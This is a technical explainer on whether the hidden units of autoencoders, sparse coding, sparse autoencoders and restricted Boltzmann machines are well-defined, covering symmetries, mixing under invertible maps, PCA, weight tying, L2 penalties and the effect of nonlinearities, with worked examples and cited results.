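# Are the hidden units of autoencoders and sparse coding well-defined, and does ordering them help?

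## What does it mean for a hidden unit to be well-defined?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal description. Its encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ (an image, say, written as a list of pixel values) into a vector $z = f(x)$, the code. Its decoder $g$ turns the code back into an approximation of the input, $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Training adjusts both to make the average squared reconstruction error over the data as small as possible:

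$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - g(f(x_i))\|^2 .$$

Each coordinate of the code is a hidden unit. What a unit stands for isn't set in advance, so researchers infer it afterwards from the inputs that activate the unit and the direction in data space that it contributes to the reconstruction. Together, these are the unit's feature. This interpretation is useful only if the unit reflects the data rather than one particular training run. For many models that is doubtful, because one can rewrite the code with quite different units and reconstruct the data just as well.

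Sparse coding arrives at a code by another route. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996 to study patches of natural images. It has no encoder. The model is a matrix $D$, the dictionary, and each input is approximately a weighted sum of a few of the dictionary's columns, the atoms. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, write the learning problem as

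$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac12\|x_i - D z_i\|^2 + \lambda\|z_i\|_1 ,$$

where no atom may be longer than 1. The last term is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts against the reconstruction error. With a suitable $\lambda$ most entries of a code end up at exactly zero. The units that do not are the support of that input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts an encoder back in front of such a dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form as

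$$z = \sigma(W(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b' ,$$

where $W$ holds the encoder's weights, $b$ and $b'$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most values to zero. The most popular rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. Hidden units far outnumber the dimensions of the input: in their tests on a small language model, 4,096 units describe vectors of 768 numbers, with 40 units active at a time. The inputs here are the activations inside another network, and the hope is that each unit picks out one thing that the network represents.

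Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard example of a method whose units are well-defined. Francis and Wills, in *Introduction to Principal Components Analysis*, illustrate it with 22 quasars and two measurements of each, the slope of the X-ray spectrum and the width of a hydrogen emission line. Once they centre both measurements on zero and scale them to the same variance, the points form an elongated cloud in the plane. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and it accounts for 88.2% of the total variance. The second lies at right angles to it and accounts for the other 11.8%. With more measurements the procedure simply continues, each new direction taking the greatest variance left at right angles to the earlier ones. The data settle everything here except the sign, since an axis can point either way along its line. (A perfectly round cloud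 would be another matter, because no direction in it is longer than any other.)

### Equally good solutions

Autoencoders and related models do not generally behave like this. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) stated the problem in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, in a form that later work still uses. For autoencoders, sparse coding and restricted Boltzmann machines (probabilistic networks with one visible and one hidden layer), they wrote, any solution belongs to a class of equally optimal ones. Reordering the units already makes that class combinatorially large, and an autoencoder also tolerates any invertible linear transformation of its innermost weights. They noted that experiments are hard to compare because results do not repeat, and that the solution training reaches is extremely sensitive to the initial weights. But they also saw an advantage in having many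 equally good solutions, because a researcher can impose extra structure on the units without making the reconstruction worse. They chose to order the units by importance, using a training method they introduced called nested dropout.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry as an invertible change of a model's parameters that leaves the loss unchanged. Chaining two symmetries or undoing one gives another symmetry, so they form a mathematical group. All the solutions that a model's symmetries turn into one another make up an equivalence class. They all have the same loss, so minimising it gives no reason to pick one over another. A solution is identifiable up to some kind of change if any two optimal solutions differ only by a change of that kind.

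Whether a hidden unit is well-defined depends on the group of transformations up to which the code is identifiable. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, consider successively smaller groups. If a code is identifiable only up to an invertible linear map, two runs hold the same information, but their individual units may have nothing in common. If it is identifiable up to a rotation or reflection, the distances between codes also agree. Individual units are well-defined only when the code is identifiable up to a signed permutation, meaning a reordering with some signs flipped. Unit 17 in one run then has a counterpart in a second run, perhaps under another number. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues stop at this group because they see no reasonable way to specify an order or a sign for the units. Methods that impose an order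 are meant to supply the order but not the sign.

### Relabelling, mixing and rival solutions

Relabelling is the harmless kind of ambiguity, because the features stay the same. Swapping two atoms of a dictionary, along with the same two entries in every code, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. So does flipping the sign of an atom and of its entries. Mairal and colleagues count $p!$ orders for $p$ atoms and $2^p$ sign patterns for each order, which for ten atoms makes about 3.7 billion copies of a single solution. Scale can be just as free. In a network whose units pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no net effect. Fixing the length of the atoms removes that freedom. The available relabellings depend on the model; for example, a sparse autoencoder whose units cannot go negative has no sign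 flips.

Mixing the units changes the features themselves. Suppose a model has two atoms, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and describes some input by the code $(3, 1)$, so that the reconstruction is $3a_1 + a_2$. If we replace the two units by their sum and their difference, the code becomes $(4, 2)$, and with the new atoms $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ and $(a_1 - a_2)/2$ the reconstruction is still $3a_1 + a_2$. In general, we can replace $z$ by $Tz$ and $D$ by $DT^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $T$, because $DT^{-1}Tz = Dz$. If the encoder is linear and the objective contains only the squared error, both versions are equally good, which is why Rippel and colleagues describe the standard linear autoencoder as recovering PCA only up to an invertible linear map. Someone who inspected the units one by one would therefore interpret the two versions differently.

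Sparsity limits mixing because the mixed atoms can require more active units. An input with the code $(3, 0)$ needs one active unit under the old atoms and two under the new ones, where its code is $(3, 3)$. For the sparse coding problem above, Mairal and colleagues report that changes of order and sign are the only transformations that work for *all* solutions. This excludes general mixing as a symmetry, but it leaves open whether two particular optimal dictionaries might differ in some other way. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) distinguishes universal symmetries, which hold at every setting of the parameters, from accidental equivalences, which hold only at some. A dead unit, one that is zero on every input, is a simple case of an accidental equivalence because its atom can point anywhere without affecting any reconstruction.

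Different sets of features can also reach the same loss, or nearly the same, without being related by a symmetry. For example, suppose each input combines a colour (red or blue) with a shape (square or circle), always at the same strength, and a dictionary can have four atoms, with at most two active at once. One possible dictionary has an atom for each colour and each shape, and uses two per input. Another has an atom for each combination, and uses one. Both reconstruct every input perfectly. If the colour and shape directions are linearly independent, no invertible mixing turns one dictionary into the other, because the combination atoms satisfy red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square, while the colour and shape atoms satisfy no such equation.

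Sparse autoencoders seem to allow many alternative sets of hidden units. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study an approximate loss that is accurate when features are so rare that they seldom occur together. This loss is zero exactly when the model reconstructs each true feature correctly on its own, and there are many ways to do that when the model has more units than there are true features. In a demonstration with four known feature directions, the loss was close to zero even though the learned directions matched none of the four. They also discuss a milder case, feature absorption, in which an apparent "dog" unit responds to three breeds but not to Border Collies, which have a separate unit. A second run might use one unit for all four breeds, or give huskies a separate unit instead.

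Some disagreements arise because training got stuck. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two units in which one unit responds to both features and the other is dead. The loss is 1, and small changes to only the encoder or only the decoder don't reduce it, although a correct solution has a loss of 0. A researcher can detect this problem by comparing losses, but can't use that comparison to detect different solutions with the same loss.

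To compare two trained models, researchers therefore first remove the relabelling by matching their atoms. They scale all atoms to the same length, compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one dictionary and every atom of the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. If the model allows sign flips, they ignore the sign of the similarity. Matching removes only differences of order, sign and scale. If two runs differ by mixing, the algorithm still returns a pairing, but a poor one. For example, if a rotation blends four perpendicular atoms evenly, no pair has a cosine above 0.5. The cut-off for a match matters because a low one can let blended atoms through. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as found again at a cosine of 0.7. An even blend of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with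 each of them, so it would pass.

To find out whether the leftover disagreement is mixing, one has to compare groups of units or fit a linear map from one code to the other. Nelson and colleagues fitted such a map between two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M. The best reordering of units left an error of 0.219 (as a fraction of the spread of the representations), and the best linear map reduced it to 0.131, so a good part of what reordering could not explain was mixing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found different feature sets in sparse autoencoders that shared their training data and differed only in their seed, the random number used to set the initial weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that fail to recur still span much the same subspaces from seed to seed. That looks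 like mixing, though only approximate, since TopK has no exact mixing symmetry. In real models there is probably no sharp line between mixing and rival solutions.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Two training runs may learn the same hidden units, and those units may also match whatever generated the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call the first property statistical identifiability and the second structural identifiability. Plainer names are run-to-run and ground-truth identifiability.

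For sparse autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues make the run-to-run notion precise as follows. Train two models independently on the same data distribution, and let $f, f'$ be their encoders and $D, D'$ their dictionaries. The model is nearly identifiable, in the limit of infinite data, if there is a signed permutation matrix $\Pi$ such that

$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D$$

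for almost every input $x$. One and the same $\Pi$ has to work for the codes and for the dictionary. This is as it should be, because a feature consists of a direction and of the inputs that activate it, and two models could share the directions while using them on different inputs. The tolerances carry the weight of the definition. If they are generous enough almost any two models qualify, so it has content only when both are small.

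Ground-truth identifiability requires this kind of agreement. If every run recovered the true features to within $\epsilon$, up to order and sign, any two runs would be within $2\epsilon$ of each other, because reordering and sign flips preserve distances. So if two runs differ by more than $2\epsilon$, at least one of them is more than $\epsilon$ from the true features.

The converse fails, as the colours and shapes show. Suppose the data come from four perpendicular directions of length 1, two for colour and two for shape, and we apply the sparse coding objective from above with four atoms and a small $\lambda$. The two dictionaries no longer tie, because describing a red square by its colour and its shape adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the sum of absolute values, while a single atom of length 1 that points at the combination adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. No dictionary can do better on an input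 of that length, so every optimal solution consists of the four combinations, up to order and sign. Run-to-run identifiability is then perfect, but no run has a unit for red.

Nobody has a list of the true features behind real activations, so researchers can directly test only whether different training runs learn the same features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello treat this consistency as a "bare minimum". Concluding that the learned features are also the true ones requires assumptions about how the data arose. The general theory of Nelson, Fumero and colleagues assumes that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process turning them into data distorts distances only a little. An autoencoder's training loss cannot confirm either assumption.

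## Why does a linear autoencoder fix a subspace but not its units?

Mixing is easiest to study in an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both plain matrices, because one can then write down every optimal solution. Let the input have $m$ coordinates and the code a smaller number $k$. The encoder computes $z = W_1x$ and the decoder computes $\hat{x} = W_2z$. If the data are centred on zero, neither needs an offset, and the reconstruction is $W_2W_1x$. The average squared error depends on the two matrices only through their product, so the mixing described earlier is available for every invertible $k \times k$ matrix $A$. In terms of the weights it is the change

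$$(W_1,\ W_2)\ \mapsto\ (AW_1,\ W_2A^{-1})$$

which leaves every reconstruction as it was.

### All the optimal solutions

Optimal solutions therefore come in large families, and two papers from the late 1980s ruled out there being several unrelated ones. *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* (Bourlard and Kamp, 1988) derived the optimal weights using only linear algebra. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) also described the rest of the loss surface.

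Since the code has only $k$ coordinates, all reconstructions lie in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. By Eckart and Young's 1936 theorem, the best such subspace is spanned by the first $k$ principal directions, and the best reconstruction of an input is its perpendicular projection onto that subspace. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the optimal product is $W_2W_1 = UU^{\top}$. This optimum is unique if the data vary in every direction and the $k$-th principal direction has strictly more variance than the next one.

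It remains to split the product into its two factors. The columns of $W_2$ have to span the same subspace as those of $U$, so $W_2 = UM$ for some invertible $M$. Then $UMW_1 = UU^{\top}$, and multiplying by $U^{\top}$ from the left gives $MW_1 = U^{\top}$. If we write $A$ for $M^{-1}$, every optimal solution has the form

$$W_1 = AU^{\top}, \qquad W_2 = UA^{-1}.$$

Each invertible matrix $A$ gives exactly one optimal solution, and there are no others. With 100 hidden units, $A$ has 10,000 entries, which the data don't determine.

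Baldi and Hornik proved that when the variances are distinct, a linear autoencoder has no local minima worse than the global one. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, from which some small change lowers the loss. So the disagreement between runs doesn't come from some of them getting stuck in a worse local minimum. Two runs that both converge to the global minimum will agree on the subspace but will generally have different matrices $A$. Baldi and Hornik expected the final matrix to look rather "random". They thought this was the main reason why earlier simulations hadn't revealed the connection with PCA, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

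### A worked example

Suppose the data have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, so that the covariance matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1, 0.25)$, and the autoencoder has two hidden units. The principal directions are the coordinate axes $e_1, e_2, e_3$. In one optimal solution the units are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$, with decoder columns $e_1$ and $e_2$. The error is the variance of the missing coordinate, 0.25. (Keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ instead gives a saddle with an error of 1, and keeping $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives one with an error of 4.)

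Now take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The code becomes $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_2)$ and the decoder columns become $e_1$ and $e_2 - e_1$. The reconstruction is

$$(x_1 + x_2)\,e_1 + x_2\,(e_2 - e_1) = x_1e_1 + x_2e_2 ,$$

exactly as before, so the error is still 0.25. For the input $(2, 1, 0.5)$ the first model has the code $(2, 1)$ and the second has $(3, 1)$, and both return $(2, 1, 0)$.

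Both units have changed. The first still contributes $e_1$ to the reconstruction, but its activation now depends on $x_2$ as well. The second has the same activations as before, but it now contributes $e_2 - e_1$ instead of $e_2$, so switching it off has a different effect. Comparing only the decoders would miss the change in the first unit, and comparing only the activations would miss the change in the second. Matching the atoms by cosine similarity with a cut-off of 0.7 would miss both changes, since the two pairs score 1 and 0.71.

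Another choice of $A$ gives the units equal variance, as in the early simulations. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the units become $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ up to sign. Each has a variance of 2.5, although the underlying components have variances of 4 and 1.

All these models share the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they give the same reconstructions. PCA on those reconstructions returns $e_1$ and $e_2$, with variances 4 and 1. The trained network therefore keeps the information about the principal components, even though its individual units don't correspond to them.

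The plane is unique only if the second variance is larger than the third. If the variances were 4, 1 and 1, $e_1$ and any direction in the plane of $x_2$ and $x_3$ would span a plane that reconstructs the data equally well. This ambiguity comes from the data, as it does for a perfectly round cloud of points, so PCA has it too. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, call it a subspace rotational indeterminacy. They regard rotation as the main reason learned representations are not reproducible.

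### Tied weights and penalties

One common design choice, tying the weights, removes part of this freedom. It makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, $W_1 = W_2^{\top}$. For the optimal solutions above, this requires $AU^{\top} = (A^{-1})^{\top}U^{\top}$, and hence $A^{\top}A = I$. So $A$ must be orthogonal, which means it is a rotation or reflection (including reorderings and sign flips). This excludes the matrix $A$ from the worked example but still allows the rotation by 45 degrees.

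An L2 penalty, which adds the sum of all squared weights to the loss, narrows the class in the same way without tying anything in advance. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, analysed the objective

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \lambda\left(\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2\right).$$

In the example, the squared weights add up to 4 before the mixing and 6 after it, so the two models no longer tie. In general, if $A$ stretches space by the factors $s_1, \dots, s_k$ (its singular values), the squared weights add up to $\sum_i (s_i^2 + 1/s_i^2)$. Each term is at least 2, with equality only when $s_i = 1$. The factorizations of the same projection with the smallest sum are therefore those in which every $s_i = 1$, which again means that $A$ is a rotation or reflection.

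The penalty also shrinks the reconstructions a little, so the projection is no longer optimal. Kunin and colleagues proved that the units can still be changed by any orthogonal transformation, and that $W_1 = W_2^{\top}$ wherever the gradient is zero. This leaves $k(k-1)/2$ numbers undetermined instead of $k^2$. With 100 units that is 4,950 instead of 10,000, and in the example only the angle of rotation is undetermined.

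The shrinkage makes it possible to recover the principal components from the decoder. Let $v_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If each of the first $k$ variances exceeds $\lambda$, the optimal decoder for the averaged loss is

$$W_2 = U S O^{\top}, \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\sqrt{1 - \lambda/v_1},\ \dots,\ \sqrt{1 - \lambda/v_k}\right),$$

where $O$ is an arbitrary orthogonal matrix. This is already a singular value decomposition, the standard way to write a matrix as a stretch along perpendicular axes between two rotations or reflections. Since directions with more variance shrink less, the stretch factors are all different, and the decomposition returns the principal directions in the right order, up to sign. In the example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the factors are about 0.97 and 0.89. Tying the weights without a penalty wouldn't allow this, because all the factors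 would be 1 and the decomposition could then return any perpendicular axes of the subspace.

Kunin and colleagues took up the problem because of a 2018 paper by Plaut, which stated as a theorem, and observed in experiments, that the singular vectors of a trained linear autoencoder's decoder are the principal directions. The symmetry under $A$ means this can't be true in general. Kunin and colleagues found that the code trained with an L2 penalty, as is common practice, and the theorem was retracted after they wrote to Plaut. In their own test, with 10,000 handwritten digits and nine hidden units, the decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions when the penalty applied to the encoder and decoder separately. They didn't match without a penalty, or with one on the product $W_2W_1$, which any invertible $A$ leaves unchanged. Penalizing the encoder and decoder separately had changed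 which solutions were optimal, and this wouldn't have been visible from the reconstruction error alone.

However, the decomposition is done after training, and the trained network's units are still arbitrary rotations of the components. Removing the rotations during training requires treating the units unequally, for example with a different penalty on each or with a nested loss, as Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) show in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*.

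### Nonlinear hidden units

Most autoencoders apply a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each hidden unit. Applying a map $A$ before this function can leave the autoencoder's output unchanged only if a later layer can undo its effect. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the invertible matrices $A$ for which some matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. It covers several functions, including the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) does the same for tanh, which is similar to the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1.

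| Hidden layer | Changes of the units that always leave the loss unchanged | Continuous freedom with $k$ units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | any invertible map | $k^2$ |
| Linear, with tied weights or an equal L2 penalty | rotations and reflections | $k(k-1)/2$ |
| ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling | $k$ |
| Tanh | reordering and sign flips | none |
| Sigmoid | reordering, and sign flips if the decoder has an offset | none |

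(The offset matters for the sigmoid because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, so a flipped unit needs a constant to make up the difference.)

With ReLUs, the mixing from the worked example can lose information. Suppose two inputs reach the hidden layer as $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$. Their codes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. If we apply $A$ before the ReLU, they arrive as $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and both codes are $(0, 0)$, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

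A short proof in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) rules out every other mixture. The matrix $A$ can't have a negative entry. If it had one in some unit's column, sending −1 to that unit and 0 to the rest would give a zero code without $A$ but a nonzero code when $A$ is applied before the ReLU. A row of $A$ also can't have two positive entries $p$ and $q$. Sending $-q$ to the first of those units and $p$ to the second would make the row total zero before the ReLU, but applying the row after the ReLU would give $qp$, which is positive, because only the $p$ survives. Each row therefore has exactly one positive entry, so $A$ can only reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors.

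Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this is a reason to interpret the individual units of a ReLU layer rather than arbitrary combinations of them. In an image classifier with ReLUs, rotating the representation reduced the share of units classed as interpretable by an automated test. Rotation did not reduce this share in two classifiers that had no activation function at the layer in question. But the symmetries do not account for all the differences between training runs. Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one trained classifier to the later layers of another, through a connection that could only reorder and rescale the units. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted linear connection did noticeably better, so the units of one run were not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

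Some ReLU networks have more freedom than the table lists. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that for a network with one hidden layer, reordering and positive rescaling are the only freedom on a dense set of parameters. Every exception therefore has networks without extra freedom arbitrarily close to it. Apart from simple cases such as dead or duplicate units, the exceptions come from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$. For example, suppose three units receive $x_1 + x_2 - 2$, $-x_1 - 1$ and $-x_2 - 1$, and the output is the sum of the units. The three inputs sum to $-4$, so reversing all their signs changes the output only by a constant, which an offset can cancel. But each unit is now active where it used to be inactive.

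Units that never switch off are another exception. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) points out that a ReLU whose inputs, weights and offset are all non-negative acts as a linear unit, and such units bring back continuous freedom. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were never negative, the mixing from the worked example would also work for ReLUs.

### Nonlinear encoders with a linear decoder

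This last exception matters because the optimum of a shallow autoencoder lies in the region where its units behave linearly. Bourlard and Kamp concluded that in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer and a linear decoder, the nonlinearity is "useless" for reproducing the input. Whatever code the encoder computes, a linear decoder with $k$ units (and an offset) can only produce points on a flat $k$-dimensional surface, and PCA already finds the best one. So a nonlinear encoder can't beat the PCA error.

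A sigmoid encoder can come as close to that error as one likes. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$. One can therefore make the encoder's weights very small, the decoder's weights correspondingly large, and cancel the $\tfrac12$ with an offset:

$$W_1 = \varepsilon AU^{\top}, \qquad W_2 = \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\,UA^{-1}.$$

In the worked example with $A = I$, an input with $x_1 = 2$ is reconstructed as 1.52 for $\varepsilon = 1$, 1.993 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 1.9999 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The same construction works for every invertible $A$. So although a sigmoid layer has hardly any exact symmetries, its nearly optimal solutions are as varied as those of a linear layer. For ReLUs and bounded data, the match can be exact, because a large enough offset keeps every unit active. A small symmetry group is therefore not enough to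 make the units well-defined.

Training does not always reach the best solution. Bourlard and Kamp tried a network with five hidden units on 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each. Further training couldn't improve the solution they had calculated, and training from random weights got stuck in various local minima with higher errors. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, found that sigmoid autoencoders fail if their weights are tied, which makes sense because the weights then can't be small in the encoder and large in the decoder. ReLU autoencoders also needed trainable offsets. When training succeeded, the error fell in steps as the network learned the principal components one after another, largest first. But at each plateau it had learned only a rotation of the leading components, so learning them in order did not give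 each component its own unit.

Japkowicz and colleagues (2000), in *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA*, object that trained nonlinear autoencoders behave differently from PCA and can be better for classification. A linear autoencoder's reconstruction error, as a function of the input, is flat or has a single valley, whereas a nonlinear autoencoder's can have several, which suits data that fall into separate clusters. This is compatible with Bourlard and Kamp's theorem, which is about the lowest possible squared error. A network that does not reach that minimum may well have learned something more useful.

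### How far the 2014 claim holds

Rippel and colleagues, citing Bourlard and Kamp, state that an autoencoder stays optimal under any invertible linear map of its innermost weights. This is right whenever the code layer is linear, even inside a deep network. If the encoder ends with $z = Wh(x)$, where $h$ stands for all its earlier layers, and the decoder begins by computing $Vz$, we can replace $W$ by $AW$ and $V$ by $VA^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $A$ without changing the output, however nonlinear the other layers are. The only requirement is that the decoder's first layer is free to absorb $A^{-1}$. Tying the weights or penalizing their size would restrict the choice of $A$.

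The statement is not true in general for ReLU code layers, because mixing the units usually changes the reconstructions. It does hold at the optimum of the shallow networks just described if the offsets can adjust to keep all units switched on, but that argument requires a linear decoder. It does not cover the deep encoders that Rippel and colleagues trained for image retrieval. Those encoders used ReLUs throughout and then thresholded each code value to 0 or 1, and a mixture of binary values is generally not binary. The units in those networks could still be reordered, so imposing an order could still remove that ambiguity, but not every invertible map could be applied to the code.

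## Can the hidden units of a restricted Boltzmann machine be pinned down?

Rippel and colleagues made their 2014 claim about restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) as well as autoencoders. An RBM has no decoder and no reconstruction error. It is a probability model for binary data, with $n$ visible units $v$ that hold the data and $K$ hidden units $h$, all of them 0 or 1. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. Côté and Larochelle (2015), in *An Infinite Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, define the model by giving each joint state an energy. In slightly different notation,

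$$E(v,h) = -\,b\cdot v - \sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j\,(w_j\cdot v + c_j), \qquad P(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight vector of hidden unit $j$, $c_j$ is its bias, $b$ is the vector of visible biases, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Given an input $v$, unit $j$ is on with probability $\sigma(w_j\cdot v + c_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.

Training tries to make the observed data as probable as possible, and the data contain only $v$. So only $P(v)$ matters, which we get by summing over all hidden states:

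$$P(v) = \frac{e^{-F(v)}}{Z}, \qquad F(v) = -\,b\cdot v - \sum_{j=1}^{K} s(w_j\cdot v + c_j), \qquad s(t) = \ln(1+e^{t}).$$

$F$ is the free energy. If the free energies of two parameter settings differ only by a constant, $Z$ absorbs the constant, and no amount of data can distinguish the settings.

### Order, and on and off

The free energy is a sum over hidden units, so their order makes no difference. Which of a unit's two states counts as "on" is just as arbitrary. To swap them for unit $j$, we change $w_j$ to $-w_j$ and $c_j$ to $-c_j$, and add the old $w_j$ to the visible biases. Since $s(-t) = s(t) - t$,

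$$(b + w_j)\cdot v + s(-w_j\cdot v - c_j) = b\cdot v + s(w_j\cdot v + c_j) - c_j ,$$

and only the constant $c_j$ is new. In a model of images, a unit that was on when a certain stroke was present is now on when the stroke is absent, and the visible biases include the stroke by default. With $K!$ orders and two labellings per unit, every setting has $K!\cdot 2^K$ equivalent versions, as many as a dictionary with $K$ atoms has orders and signs. Matching can undo all of this, provided that it ignores the sign of the weights.

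After a single step of ordinary training, though, two equivalent settings can represent different distributions. The gradient for the weight between $v_i$ and $h_j$ is the average of $v_ih_j$ under the data minus its average under the model. The swap replaces $h_j$ with $1-h_j$, which adds an extra term to the gradient whenever the average of $v_i$ differs between the data and the model. *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2013) proves that the settings stay equivalent if one subtracts an offset from every variable and flips the offsets along with the variables.

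### Why binary units resist mixing

Whether an RBM also allows mixing depends on the kind of hidden unit. Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, compare several kinds by rewriting $P(v)$ as a model in which the visible units interact directly. If the hidden units are linear, meaning that they take real values with Gaussian noise, integrating over them gives

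$$P(v) \propto \exp\!\left(b\cdot v + \tfrac12\, v^{\top}W^{\top}W\,v\right),$$

where $W$ has one row per hidden unit. The weights matter only through $W^{\top}W$, which stays the same if we rotate the hidden units by replacing $W$ with $OW$ for an orthogonal matrix $O$. This is the freedom that a linear autoencoder with tied weights has.

Linear hidden units produce only pairwise interactions. Using a theorem from 1939, Bulso and Roudi show that any other kind of hidden unit produces interactions of every order, except for particular choices of weights. This includes binary units, whose interactions generally change when the weights are rotated. Suppose there are two visible and two hidden units, with $w_1 = (2, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 2)$ and no biases. Each visible unit connects to its own hidden unit, so the visible units are independent. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the weights into $(\sqrt2,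 \sqrt2)$ and $(-\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$. With linear hidden units, the interactions stay the same, because $W^{\top}W$ is four times the identity matrix in both cases. With binary hidden units, the visible units now have an interaction of about $-0.15$, which no choice of visible biases can cancel.

### Counting dimensions

This example rules out one rotation, but some other continuous change to the parameters might still leave $P(v)$ the same. If such a change were always possible, the set of distributions the model can represent would have fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. An RBM has $nK + n + K$ parameters, and a distribution over $2^n$ visible states has $2^n - 1$ free probabilities. Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels (2009), in *Geometry of the Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, conjectured that the dimension is always the smaller of these two numbers, which means it is less than the number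 of parameters only when there are more parameters than free probabilities.

Their partial proof replaces $s$ with a ReLU, which can only lower the dimension. The visible states are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube. Each hidden unit is now zero on one side of a hyperplane and linear on the other, so its parameters affect only the corners on the linear side. A hyperplane can separate a corner and its $n$ neighbours from the rest, and these $n+1$ corners are just enough to determine the unit's $n+1$ parameters. If the chosen corners differ from one another in at least three bits, these groups don't overlap, so each unit can have its own. Coding theory provides such sets of corners, which it uses to correct transmission errors. With 19 visible units, the argument works for up to 20,480 hidden units, and a related one covers 31,744 or more. Montúfar and Morton (2015) later proved the conjecture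 for all sizes in *Dimension of Marginals of Kronecker Product Models*.

An RBM with 784 visible units (one for each pixel of a small image) and 500 hidden units can represent a 393,284-dimensional set of distributions, with one dimension for each parameter. Montúfar (2018) explains in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that almost every distribution in such a model therefore comes from only finitely many parameter settings, so binary units have no general mixing symmetry. The exceptions include distributions produced with a dead unit, because the bias of a unit with zero weights can take any value without changing $P(v)$.

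This is only local identifiability. No other setting close to a typical one gives the same distribution, but there could be more distant ones besides the $K!\cdot 2^K$ relabellings. Similarly, the function $x^3 - x$ has one parameter and its values fill a line, but it is zero at $-1$, 0 and 1. According to Montúfar, finding all the settings that give a particular distribution is a problem that needs more work.

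Cueto, Morton and Sturmfels show that a restricted Boltzmann machine with a single hidden unit is a mixture of two distributions, one for each hidden state, and that the visible units are independent within each. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal to show that three or more visible variables generally determine such a mixture up to swapping its components. With at least three visible units, the hidden unit is therefore generally determined except for which of its two states is labelled "on".

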